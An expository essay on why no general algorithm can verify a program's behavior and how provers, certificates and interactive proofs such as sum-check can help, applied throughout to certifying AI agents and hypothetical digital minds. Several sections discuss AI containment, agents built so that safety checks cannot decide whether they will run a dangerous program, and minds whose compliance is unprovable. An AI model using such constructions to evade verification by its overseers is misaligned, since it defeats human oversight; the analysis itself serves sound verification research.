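# Interactive proofs and prover-assisted verification of what a computation does

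## Why no general check of a program's behavior exists

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true. The verifier has much less computing power than the prover and does not trust it. Computer scientists introduced these proofs in 1985, and they let a weak machine check the results of computations it could never carry out itself. Similarly, in prover-assisted verification, whoever runs a program supplies evidence about what it does, and someone with fewer resources checks that evidence. No tool can determine how every program will behave just by reading its text, for reasons that go back to the 1930s.

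### Programs and minds as machines

The usual mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a device with a finite list of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares that each hold at most one symbol. At every step the device looks at one square. Its current state and the symbol in that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. A machine's table of rules is finite, so another machine can take it as input. Turing wrote out in full a universal machine that reads the description of any machine and reproduces what that machine would print. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a limited tape, and a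 program in any ordinary language corresponds to some table of rules.

A digital mind would be a mind that consists of a running computation, such as a conscious AI or a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a human brain (a brain emulation). Nobody knows of one that exists. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that conscious experience does not require biological neurons and that a faithful enough emulation would be conscious. About present AI systems, it says only that it is "not obvious" whether they are conscious to some degree. Other philosophers reject the premise that consciousness does not require biological neurons. Turing matched each "state of mind" of a person calculating on paper to one state of a machine, but his argument was about calculation, not experience. The theorems hold for all programs, so they would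 apply to any mind that is a running program.

Bostrom and Shulman also think protective rules may have to cover harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thought, because a digital mind could create other minds inside its own and abuse them. An inspector enforcing such a rule would have to know what a program does, and the program's text is the natural place to look.

### Rice's theorem

A syntactic property of a program concerns only its text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting them. A semantic property concerns what the program does when it runs, however it is written. The rest of this section uses the example of whether the program ever sends a certain forbidden message. Searching the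 text for the message does not settle this, because the program may assemble the message from harmless pieces or contain it in a branch that no run ever reaches.

Rice (1953) proved a general limit on checking programs in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In modern terms, no algorithm can take the text of any program and always stop with a correct answer about whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behavior. A property is one of behavior if any two programs that behave alike either both have it or both lack it, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

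The proof starts from the halting problem, which is the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program D could always decide this correctly. Then one could write a program G that takes the text of a program n and uses D to check whether n halts when given its own text as input. G loops forever if D outputs "halts" and stops if D outputs "does not halt". When G is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what D outputs about that run. D is wrong in this case, which contradicts the assumption, so no such program D can exist.

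Suppose a program F could always correctly determine, from any program's text, whether that program ever sends the forbidden message. Given any program A and input w, we can write a new program Q with two instructions. The first runs A on w inside a simulation that blocks every message A would send. The second sends the forbidden message. Q reaches the second instruction if and only if A halts on w, so F's answer about Q is also the answer to whether A halts on w. Because a mechanical procedure that always finishes can write Q from A and w, F would solve the halting problem, so F cannot exist either. Computer scientists call this kind of translation a reduction.

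The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published a two-line version of the argument, in which a program calls another program, A, and then calls an unsafe function. According to CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the unsafe function runs if and only if A halts. That is not quite right, since A might call the unsafe function itself and then loop for ever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, closes the gap by having the outer program hide whatever A does.

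The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property P, not just those involving messages. Let the silent program be one that runs forever and does nothing observable. Because P is non-trivial, some program B differs from the silent program in whether it has P. Let Q be a program that silently runs A on w and then behaves exactly like B. If A never halts on w, Q behaves like the silent program, but if it halts, Q behaves like B. Correctly deciding whether Q has P would therefore also decide whether A halts on w, which proves the theorem.

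The forbidden-message case predates Rice's theorem by seventeen years. Turing's main impossibility result in 1936 was that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine goes on printing digits for ever. He then used it to show that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine M ever prints a given symbol, say 0. Given a tester for this, another machine could apply it in turn to M and to altered copies of M, the first with M's first 0 replaced by a different mark, the next with its first two zeros replaced, and so on. This machine would print a 0 whenever it found that one of them never prints 0. It would therefore never print 0 if and only if M prints 0 infinitely often, so applying the tester to it would settle whether M does. Doing the same for the digit 1 would then settle whether M prints digits for ever, which is impossible by the first result.

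### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. Rice said so immediately after stating the result: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued from limits of this kind that total containment of an AI far more intelligent than any human is impossible in principle. Press reports turned that into the claim that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences. CSER replied that no procedure settles every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. In the forum thread *Rice's Theorem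 says that AIs can't determine much*, a reader concluded that no agent could learn anything reliable from another agent's source code. One reply pointed to Coq, a programming language whose type checker accepts only programs that halt.

Programmers can also build toward a proof from the start. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) observe that combining a finite stock of components with a proven property, using only operations that preserve it, yields an infinite family of systems that all have the property. An inspector given an arbitrary program has no guarantee that it was built this way, which is why requiring programmers to supply a proof looks more promising than requiring them to submit to inspection.

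It is harder to say whether a mind counts as a "particular program" in this sense. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could execute arbitrary programs as subroutines, and CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that does not. That answer is now less convincing than the rest of CSER's reply, because AI agents routinely write and run code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model such an agent as a fixed language model that sends programs to a computing device and reads the results. Their example agent runs a harmless tool on its input and, if the tool ever returns, runs a dangerous program. For a suitable tool, no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether this agent will run the dangerous program. Limiting the check to one fixed program is therefore not always enough to make it possible. A digital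 mind with enough scratch memory could create the same problem by deciding to work through a long calculation and send the forbidden message when it finishes.

Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to defeat the checker that judges them, and found that the hard cases were concentrated in the second group. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary software, but it is weaker evidence about minds, which are not random programs and might, unlike most software, have reasons to be hard to predict.

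Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not rule out checking them in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations. If it receives no outside input and has not sent the forbidden message after 2^m steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never send the message. But for 300 bits, which hold fewer than forty letters of text, 2^m is already about 10^90. A cleverer checker cannot always avoid the work. Pérez-Acle fixes a time limit of T steps and constructs a short program that runs the checker on its own code, then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Any verdict reached within the limit is wrong, so a checker that is never wrong must spend about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor. Franco and Gershenson reach a related result for agents with limits on context, stored values and running time. For these agents the safety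 question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Their result implies long running times only on the standard but unproved assumption that some of those problems have no fast solution, whereas Pérez-Acle's bound needs no such assumption.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a single fixed finite system, but concludes that a system can remain certified only if it has stopped changing its own behavior. This conclusion seems too strong. The theorem behind it rules out an algorithm that can check every self-modifying system, but it does not prevent a particular system from remaining certified if it adopts each change only with a proof that the change is safe.

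### Questions with half an answer

For some undecidable questions, a procedure can still confirm one of the two answers. Anyone who wants to know whether a program ever sends the forbidden message can run it and watch. If the message appears, the answer is "yes". If it has not appeared after a year, it still might, so the answer remains unknown. A problem is in the class RE (short for recursively enumerable) if some procedure can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time, and in the class coRE if some procedure can do the same for every "no" answer. "This program halts" and "this program sends the forbidden message" are both in RE. "This program never sends the forbidden message" is in coRE, because observing the message once refutes it. A problem in both classes is decidable, because if the two confirming procedures are run in alternation, one of them must eventually succeed.

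Rice's paper already contains this asymmetry. His first theorem shows, in effect, that one can list all the programs whose output includes a given number k by running every program side by side and noting each one that produces k. His later result shows that no method can also identify all the programs that never produce it. Checking rules of conduct tends to be the second kind of problem, because they forbid things, and a program complies with a prohibition only if it never does what is forbidden.

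Rules that require a program to do something can be even harder to check. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program must eventually answer every request, with requests numbered from 0. Given a program A, one can write a program that, on request n, simulates A for n steps and answers unless A has halted by then. This program answers every request exactly when A never halts. A second program ignores the request number, runs A, and answers once A has halted, so it breaks the rule exactly when A never halts. No general method can confirm that a program never halts, so none can confirm that a program follows this rule or that it breaks it. The question therefore lies outside both RE and coRE.

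### Provers, verifiers and the reach of a claim

So far the checker, or verifier, has worked alone. A proof system adds a prover, a party that knows or can compute more than the verifier and wants a claim accepted. The verifier has little computing power and does not trust the prover. The system must be both complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get every true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get a false claim accepted, except with a small stated probability. Both are needed because a verifier could be complete just by accepting every claim, or sound just by rejecting every claim.

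The simplest evidence a prover can offer is a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that the verifier can check on its own. To show that a program sends the forbidden message, the prover can name the step at which this happens, such as step 4,112,907, and the verifier can run the program to that step to check. This avoids an open-ended search, but the verifier must still run more than four million steps, and reducing that number requires an interactive protocol. No step count can show that a program never sends the message. A mathematical proof may show this, but no sound system of certificates covers every program that never sends it.

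How much a prover can do depends heavily on the scope of the claim. Suppose a digital mind ran all day yesterday. "During that run it did not send the forbidden message" is a claim about a single finished run on a given input. Anyone who has the program, its starting state and a complete record of its input can settle the claim by repeating the run. If the program makes random choices, the record must include the random bits, which, as Franco and Gershenson note, one can always treat as extra input. Undecidability does not arise here, because the run is over. But repeating the run takes computation, and the mind must hand over everything it took in that day.

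"It never sends the message, whatever anyone says to it" is a claim about all runs, covering every input with no time limit. Rice's theorem applies to claims of this form. If a claim about all runs is bounded, for example to a million steps on every 1,000-bit input, it is decidable, but plain testing would have to go through 2^1000 inputs.

Even after one run of a program has been checked, proving that all its runs are clean can require solving an open problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden act as soon as it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long and easy to read. Every run so far would have been clean, since mathematicians have found no such number below 4 × 10^18. To certify that every run will be clean, someone would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which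 nobody has done.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a fixed verifier that must recognize all valid behavior by general rules will fail on sufficiently complex cases, and proposes that systems instead supply certificates, which are proofs that the verifier only has to check. Somebody still has to find each proof, and it must use rules that the verifier already accepts. Does requiring a proof avoid undecidability, or does it only move the difficulty from the verifier to the prover? If the prover is a mind, how much work would it have to do to meet the requirement, and how much privacy and freedom to choose its own design would it lose?

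## What theorems on computability say a prover can add

A prover can overcome undecidability for claims in RE but not for other claims. A step count can certify any claim that a program eventually does a particular thing, such as halting, sending the forbidden message or filing a report it owes. If the claim is false, no valid step count exists, so a dishonest prover cannot get it accepted. No algorithm can decide all of these claims, but an honest prover can get every true one accepted.

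*Favorite Theorems* (2024), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, uses halting to illustrate that if the verifier may be any program that always finishes, a prover can establish exactly the RE claims. The step count shows that a prover can establish every RE claim. To see that it can establish no others, suppose a verifier accepts some certificate for every true claim of a certain kind and none for a false one. Someone without a prover could then confirm any true claim by feeding the verifier every finite string in turn, shortest first, until it accepts one. The claims were therefore already in RE, and the prover only removes the need to search for a certificate.

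Letting the verifier question the prover does not widen the range of claims that can be established. Even if the verifier tosses coins, as long as it always finishes, one can list every finite table of answers, compute the exact probability that the verifier accepts each table, and stop when that probability exceeds one half. Two provers who share entangled quantum particles can also establish only RE claims, though with a far faster verifier.

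Saving the search can help a lot, but rerunning the program may still take far too long. No computable formula gives an upper limit on how long a halting program of a given length can run, since anyone with such a formula could decide whether a program halts by running it for that long. So a digital mind could hold a correct certificate that it will eventually finish some task, and no verifier would have time to check it by rerunning the mind.

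### Compliant programs without certificates

A program is compliant if it never sends the forbidden message on any input. If a verifier that always halts accepted a certificate for every compliant program and for no other program, compliance would be in RE, like everything else a prover can establish. Compliance is also in coRE, so it would be decidable, which Rice's theorem rules out.

Every sound verifier therefore rejects infinitely many compliant programs, no matter what their provers send. If it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the verifier as a list of exceptions and obtain a perfect verifier, which cannot exist. This holds whether the certificates are mathematical proofs, design documents or the transcript of a year of tests, provided that they are finite and that checking them always ends.

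*Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, a blog post on teaching this material, applies the same reasoning to mathematics. If a sound theory could prove every true statement about whether a program halts, one could decide halting by listing the theory's proofs until one showed that the program halts or that it runs forever. Halting is undecidable, so no such theory exists. This is a version of the incompleteness theorem Gödel proved in 1931.

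### A program that complies and cannot prove it

Gödel's method also yields a specific program that a given standard of proof wrongly rejects. A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a program can check whether a text is a correct proof. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Suppose an inspector accepts only proofs in T as certificates. Assume also that T can prove what any program does in any given finite number of steps, and that T is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation.

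*Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) presents Gödel's proof as a program that searches for a proof that it runs forever, and halts if it finds one. The version used here, called g, sends the forbidden message instead of halting. It first reconstructs its own text, which any program can do with a standard trick. It then goes through all finite texts, shortest first, and checks whether each is a proof in T that g is compliant. If it finds one, it sends the forbidden message.

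Suppose T contains a proof that g is compliant. Then g would reach that proof after finitely many steps and send the message. T can prove whatever happens in a finite run, so T would also prove that g sends the message, which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, no such proof exists, and g searches forever without sending anything. This means g is compliant, but T cannot prove it.

Nothing about g is exotic. Fenner estimates that a student who did well in a compilers course could write the original program in about a month.

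The prover can't send the argument two paragraphs above as a proof that g complies, because that argument assumes T is consistent. T can prove "if T is consistent, then g is compliant". If T could also prove its own consistency, it would prove g compliant, which it cannot do. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Anyone who accepts proofs in T already relies on T's consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. But T's consistency is not among its axioms, so the inspector must reject a proof that assumes it.

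Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, describes a program that lists the consequences of ZFC one after another and halts if it finds a contradiction. The program does not refer to itself. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Aaronson and Yedidia also quantify the problem using Turing machines with 8,000 states. The number in the title is the most steps that any such machine can take before halting, and a two-symbol machine of that size takes up only about 30 kilobytes.

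A digital mind could easily make its own compliance unprovable. Suppose it searches indefinitely for a contradiction in ordinary mathematics and resolves to send the forbidden message if it finds one. It has no hostile intent and will almost certainly never send the message, but it cannot prove this from the axioms of ordinary mathematics. To pass inspection, it would have to give up the resolution, which would restrict its design without making the inspector any safer.

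A proof requirement meets an obstacle even for a mind that acts only when it has seen a proof in T that the act is harmless. Proving in T that such a mind complies on every input requires proving in T that no input can contain a valid proof that some plainly harmful act is harmless, which amounts to proving T's own consistency. Fenner derives the general form of this obstacle, Löb's theorem, by which T can prove "if this statement has a proof in T, then it is true" only for statements that T proves anyway.

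### Stronger theories

Let T′ be T with the missing assumption, that T is consistent, added as an axiom. T′ proves in a few lines that g is compliant, and it also certifies the mind that waits for proofs in T. But T′ is also a formal theory, so it has its own version of g, which searches for proofs in T′. Adding the consistency of T′ as an axiom gives a third theory with the same defect, and Fenner points out that repeating this never produces a complete theory.

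In 1939 Turing extended the process past every finite stage, using infinite ordinal numbers to label the further stages. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) recounts his theorem that, for every true claim that a program never does something, some stage of the process proves the claim. Turing nevertheless called the theorem "of no value". Specifying an infinite stage requires a notation for it, and Turing's proof encodes the claim in that notation. An inspector would need to know that the notation really describes an ordinal, which in these cases is no easier than knowing that the program complies.

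Feferman went further in 1962, showing that every true statement of arithmetic becomes provable if one adds principles stronger than consistency. This would cover even duties such as answering every request, which are in neither RE nor coRE. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), his proof, like Turing's, uses non-standard definitions of a theory's axioms, so it helps an inspector no more than Turing's does.

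An inspector can trust a proof in T that a mind obeys a prohibition as long as T is consistent. If the mind broke the prohibition, it would do so at some finite step, and T would prove that too, making T inconsistent. But a consistent theory can still prove that a compliant mind breaks a rule. Fenner notes that adding the negation of an unprovable truth to T gives a theory that is still consistent but proves that a certain program halts, even though it runs forever. An inspector who wants to show that a mind will break a rule should therefore ask for the input and the step at which it does so, not just a proof that such a step exists.

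### Rejecting the compliant

Requiring a proof thus replaces a question that no algorithm can answer with a check that an ordinary computer can run. But the check rejects some programs that would never break the rule, whatever the axioms, the certificate format or the skill of the prover.

Limiting the length of proofs rules out more compliant programs. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI that must attach a proof of safety to every action cannot take safe actions whose proofs exceed the allowed complexity. No computable limit is long enough for every program that T can prove compliant, even if the limit grows with the length of the program. If a formula gave such a limit, we could decide whether T can prove a program compliant by checking every text up to that length. A program could then apply this procedure to itself, send the forbidden message if the answer is "yes", and stop if the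 answer is "no". T would be inconsistent if the answer were "yes", and a "no" would be wrong because tracing the program until it stopped would give a proof in T that it is compliant.

These proofs don't show how often real minds would be wrongly rejected. The programs in them are built to defeat a theory or a limit, and few minds would have a reason to resemble them. Wrongful rejections are more likely to happen because a proof exists but nobody has found it, as may be the case for the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture. More mathematical work can reduce the number of such cases.

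### Published arguments about AI compliance

Several recent papers apply these theorems to AI, and some of them claim more than the theorems support. Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, argues that a developer or regulator cannot determine in advance whether an AI system will consistently follow an ethical norm, because the halting problem rules out a method that works for all systems on all allowed inputs. Brennan also doubts that the legal system can fill the gap. The first claim is right about a regulator who must reach a correct verdict on every system. But the law can also put the burden of proof on the developer, as it does with new medicines, and keep a system out of use until the developer has shown that it complies. Because of undecidability, this rule would reject some compliant systems, which a legislature may or may not find acceptable. A proof requirement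 does not settle Brennan's doubts about how liability rules would work in concrete cases.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, draws the broader conclusion from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This confuses what a system could run with what it does run. An ordinary computer is just as expressive, yet many of its programs are entirely predictable.

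Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and fast at once. Part of the argument rests on established hardness results and holds under the usual assumption that P and NP differ. The rest is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish a good system from a bad one that differs only on untested inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that have a single setting θ between 0 and 1, output 1 on every input above θ, and count as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The aligned system with θ = 0.04 and the misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so tests elsewhere cannot distinguish them.

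But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and such a verifier can read θ. Even a tester could try the input 0.05, which gives the right verdict in every case except θ = 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound on errors holds only because he places the boundary after the tester has chosen its inputs. The argument is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it does not apply to proofs about a program's text.

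Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method that tracks the range of values each unit can take, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. This is weak evidence for the general claim. An exact check would be quick, because the 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each. The network was also right on only 95% of grid points, so it may have violated the requirement somewhere in the square, in which case a sound method should not certify the whole square.

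Gumbau Mezquita likewise treats the verifier as a tester and argues that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a finite part of a system's behavior, so the rest could always contain violations. But a proof by induction is a finite text that covers infinitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a general AI could supervise another general AI, so every supervisor would need a further supervisor above it. A prover removes the need for this chain, because Fenner's proof checker is a fixed program that a student could write in a few weeks, and it can check proofs about systems far more capable than itself. A milder regress remains, from T to T′, because somebody has to trust a theory that cannot prove its own soundness.

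Hasan's argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* fails for a different reason. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Hasan lets x encode a single interaction, consisting of an input, the system's output and the policy that applies. Hasan's theorem is that, for large enough n, T cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies and K(x) > n".

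Suppose T proved such a statement for n equal to a million. A short program could search through T's proofs until it found the first statement of this form, then output the x in it. That program needs only the rules of T, a proof checker and the number n, which together take up far less than a million bits. So x would have a short description, and T would have proved something false.

This proof does not depend on compliance. It still works if we replace "x complies" with "0 = 0", because the only difficulty is proving that x is complex. The proof therefore does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity. For any policy that a program can decide case by case, T proves every true instance of compliance, because T can prove the result of any finite calculation. For example, a policy might require a car to keep a minimum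 stopping distance. If the record of one decision contains a million random bits of sensor data, T cannot prove that the data are complex, but it can still prove that the distance was long enough.

Hasan sensibly proposes attaching a proof to each instance. But a program that checks these proofs is itself a fixed verifier, so the remedy would also fail if the corollary were true.

### Finite machines

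*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025; journal version of a 2024 preprint) proposes to restore decidability by requiring every AI system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues argue that once halting is decidable, other properties are too, including alignment.

Requiring a program to halt on every input does not make its compliance decidable. Given any program A, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs A for n steps, and sends the forbidden message only if A has halted by then. This program always halts, but it is compliant exactly when A never halts. The same construction works for a robot, which could act once a second, run A one step further between actions, and do something forbidden if A ever halts. *Impossibility Results for Online Verification* (2021) observes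 that Rice's theorem does not apply directly to robots, because they interact with their surroundings and always act within a finite time, but this robot's compliance is still undecidable. To make compliance decidable, one has to limit the input length and the total running time as well. Melo and colleagues assume inputs of a fixed length L in their main example, a neural network that an inspector could check on all 2^L inputs.

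They compare their time limit to biological mortality. It would be an ordinary timeout for most software, but it would give a digital mind a fixed lifespan unless the inspector kept certifying further stretches of running time.

The usual objection to applying undecidability results to actual machines is that every real computer has limited memory. For one mind on a fixed machine, with inputs of limited length, an exhaustive check would settle the question, and a written record of that check would be a proof in T. In reply, Gumbau Mezquita argues that certifying a rule for all finite machines at once is still undecidable, by a theorem Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But an inspector checking one mind on one machine does not need to cover all finite machines.

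The better reply is that exhaustive checking takes too long. Melo and colleagues contrast 2^80 states, which they consider tractable, with the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with one megabit of memory. Checking 2^80 states at 10^18 a second would take about two weeks, while 2^1,000,000 is a number with more than 300,000 digits. They also say that checking a computer requires a much larger computer. The check does need much more time, but it doesn't need much more memory. For a machine that takes no input, a copy of its memory and a step counter of the same size are enough.

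*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects hardness results for cleverer methods. Checking even simple properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. For one simplified kind of transformer, the design behind language models, it is EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst cases need an exponential amount of memory. Großmann concedes that these results concern worst cases and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

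A version of g also works on finite machines. It searches only texts of up to N characters for a proof in T of its own compliance, and stops if it finds none. By the same argument, no such proof exists, so this g complies. Its search is finite, so tracing the entire run gives a proof in T that it complies, but every proof in T that it complies is longer than N characters. With N set at a billion, the program fits on an ordinary laptop. In T′ the proof takes a few pages. For finite machines, then, a stronger theory can make an impossibly long proof short enough to send, but it does not make more compliant programs provable.

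The asymmetry between violations and compliance also holds when certificates must be short, not just finite. To show that a ReLU network breaks a rule, a prover can send one bad input, which the verifier checks by running the network once. If every compliant network also had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. Under this limit, however, interaction does help. As *Favorite Theorems* notes, a verifier that asks random questions can become confident that a graph has no valid coloring, although nobody knows of short certificates for all such claims.

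## How a weak verifier checks a long computation

A certificate is a finished text that the verifier reads. In 1985, two papers gave the verifier a more active role. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, proposed proofs in which the verifier asks questions and tolerates a very small chance of believing something false. László Babai proposed a similar scheme, in which the prover sees each of the verifier's coin tosses as soon as it happens.

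### Why questions and coin tosses help

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) describes an early example about square numbers. Modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts, the squares of 1 to 6 are all 1, 2 or 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7. The verifier secretly picks a random number r from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. It sends r² on heads and 3r² on tails, and the prover must say which side came up. An honest prover can always answer, because r² is 1, 2 or 4 and 3r² is 3, 5 or 6. If the prover made the same claim about 2, which is a square, the verifier would send r² or 2r². Both produce 1, 2 and 4 equally often, so any prover would have to guess, and a false claim would survive 20 rounds about one time in a million.

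When the modulus is 7, the verifier can check the claim alone. If the modulus has hundreds of digits and the verifier does not know its factors, nobody knows a fast way to do that, but the verifier's part in the conversation with the prover is still easy.

The method needs both the coins and the conversation. Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that if the verifier had no coins, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, which would be an ordinary certificate. A verifier that tosses coins but asks nothing probably gains little too, because most researchers believe it can check only claims in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers already have short certificates.

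### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the sum-check protocol in 1990, and most efficient interactive proofs now build on it. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs of 0s and 1s. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the integers from 0 to 100 with every result reduced modulo 101.

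Take g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1 modulo 101. Its values are g(0,0) = 1, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 3 and g(1,1) = 4, which add up to 9. The protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 9 and sends the polynomial 5X + 2. An honest prover finds it by leaving the first variable open and adding over the second: g(X,0) + g(X,1) = (2X + 1) + (3X + 1).
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and checks that these add up to 9.
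3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and sends it to the prover. Since 5 × 10 + 2 = 52, the prover must now show that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 52.
4. The prover sends 10Y + 21, which is g(10,Y). The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 21 and 31, add up to 52.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and gets 10 × 7 + 21 = 91. It then works out g(10,7) = 70 + 20 + 1 = 91 by itself and accepts.

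Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, until a single value of g remains.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. Its first polynomial must have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 10, so the prover cannot send the true polynomial, 5X + 2. It might send 6X + 2 instead. Two different straight lines meet at most once, even modulo 101, and these two meet only at X = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover still has a false claim to defend. If the verifier picks 10, the prover must show that the remaining sum is 62, when it is really 52. It might send 20Y + 21, which agrees with the true polynomial, 10Y + 21, only at Y = 0. If the verifier then picks 7, the prover's polynomial gives 161, which is 60 modulo 101. The verifier rejects because g(10,7) is 91.

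In each round, at most one number out of 101 lets the cheater escape detection, so its chance of success is at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. The best possible cheater succeeds with probability 201/10,201, just under this bound. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d numbers. For v variables, each with degree at most d, the cheater's chance of success is therefore at most vd divided by the size of the field. Practical systems often use fields with at least 2^128 elements. With 1,000 variables of degree 3, the chance is then less than 1 in 10^35.

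The prover must send its polynomial before it learns which number the verifier will pick. A cheater who knew in advance that the verifier would pick 10 could send 90X + 61. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 212, which is 10 modulo 101, so it passes the first check for the false sum. At X = 10 it gives 52, the true value, so the cheater could continue honestly from there.

The verifier's own calculation of g(10,7) matters just as much. Wang points out that without it, a prover could run the whole protocol on a different polynomial without contradicting itself. So the verifier must know g, or at least be able to compute it at one random point.

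The protocol saves no work when there are only two variables. With 50 variables, the sum has about 10^15 terms, but the verifier only has to check 50 short polynomials and compute g once.

### From a program to a polynomial

Suppose a logical formula takes the n bits of a program's input and is true exactly when the program sends the forbidden message. The program complies on every input if the number of inputs that make the formula true is zero. To prove this with sum-check, we replace "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The resulting expression matches the formula when every variable is 0 or 1, but it also has a value when the variables are other numbers in the field.

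For example, a program might send the message if at least one of x and y is true and both are false, which never happens. The formula becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y). This is 0 for all four combinations of 0 and 1, but for x = 2 and y = 3 it is −2, or 99 modulo 101. The verifier uses random numbers to test the polynomial at points like this one, which are not actual inputs of the program.

This makes sum-check much stronger than testing. If one input out of 2^50 triggers the message, a million random tests have about one chance in a billion of finding it. In sum-check the true sum would be 1, and a prover claiming 0 would almost certainly fail. The verifier should insist on working modulo a prime larger than the number of possible inputs. Modulo 101, for example, a program with exactly 101 forbidden inputs would have a sum of 0.

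A table can record a program's run, with one row for the contents of memory at each step. Each entry depends on only a few entries in the row before, and a formula can check all these dependencies, but the formula is as large as the table. Very long runs have a shorter description. A program gets from memory state A to memory state B in 2^k steps if there is a midpoint C such that, for both pairs (A, C) and (C, B), it gets from the first state to the second in 2^(k−1) steps. Repeating this halving gives a short formula for an exponentially long run, with many uses of "there is" and "for all".

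### Bounded claims and the prover's work

Adi Shamir showed how to prove such formulas interactively, building on the work of Lund and colleagues. "For all x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes the polynomial for "or" applied to the same two values. Each of these operations can double the degree, so the protocol adds rounds that lower the degree without changing any value at 0 or 1.

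The result is the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which some prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Interactive proofs with a single prover cannot handle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one by one and calculate the best prover's chance of success.

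Many bounded claims about all runs are in PSPACE, including Franco and Gershenson's safety question about AI agents with limited resources. For example, one can check whether a program sends the forbidden message within a million steps on any 1,000-bit input by trying the inputs in turn and reusing the same memory each time. The theorem therefore lets an inspector check such claims without going through all 2^1000 inputs, but it doesn't help with unbounded claims.

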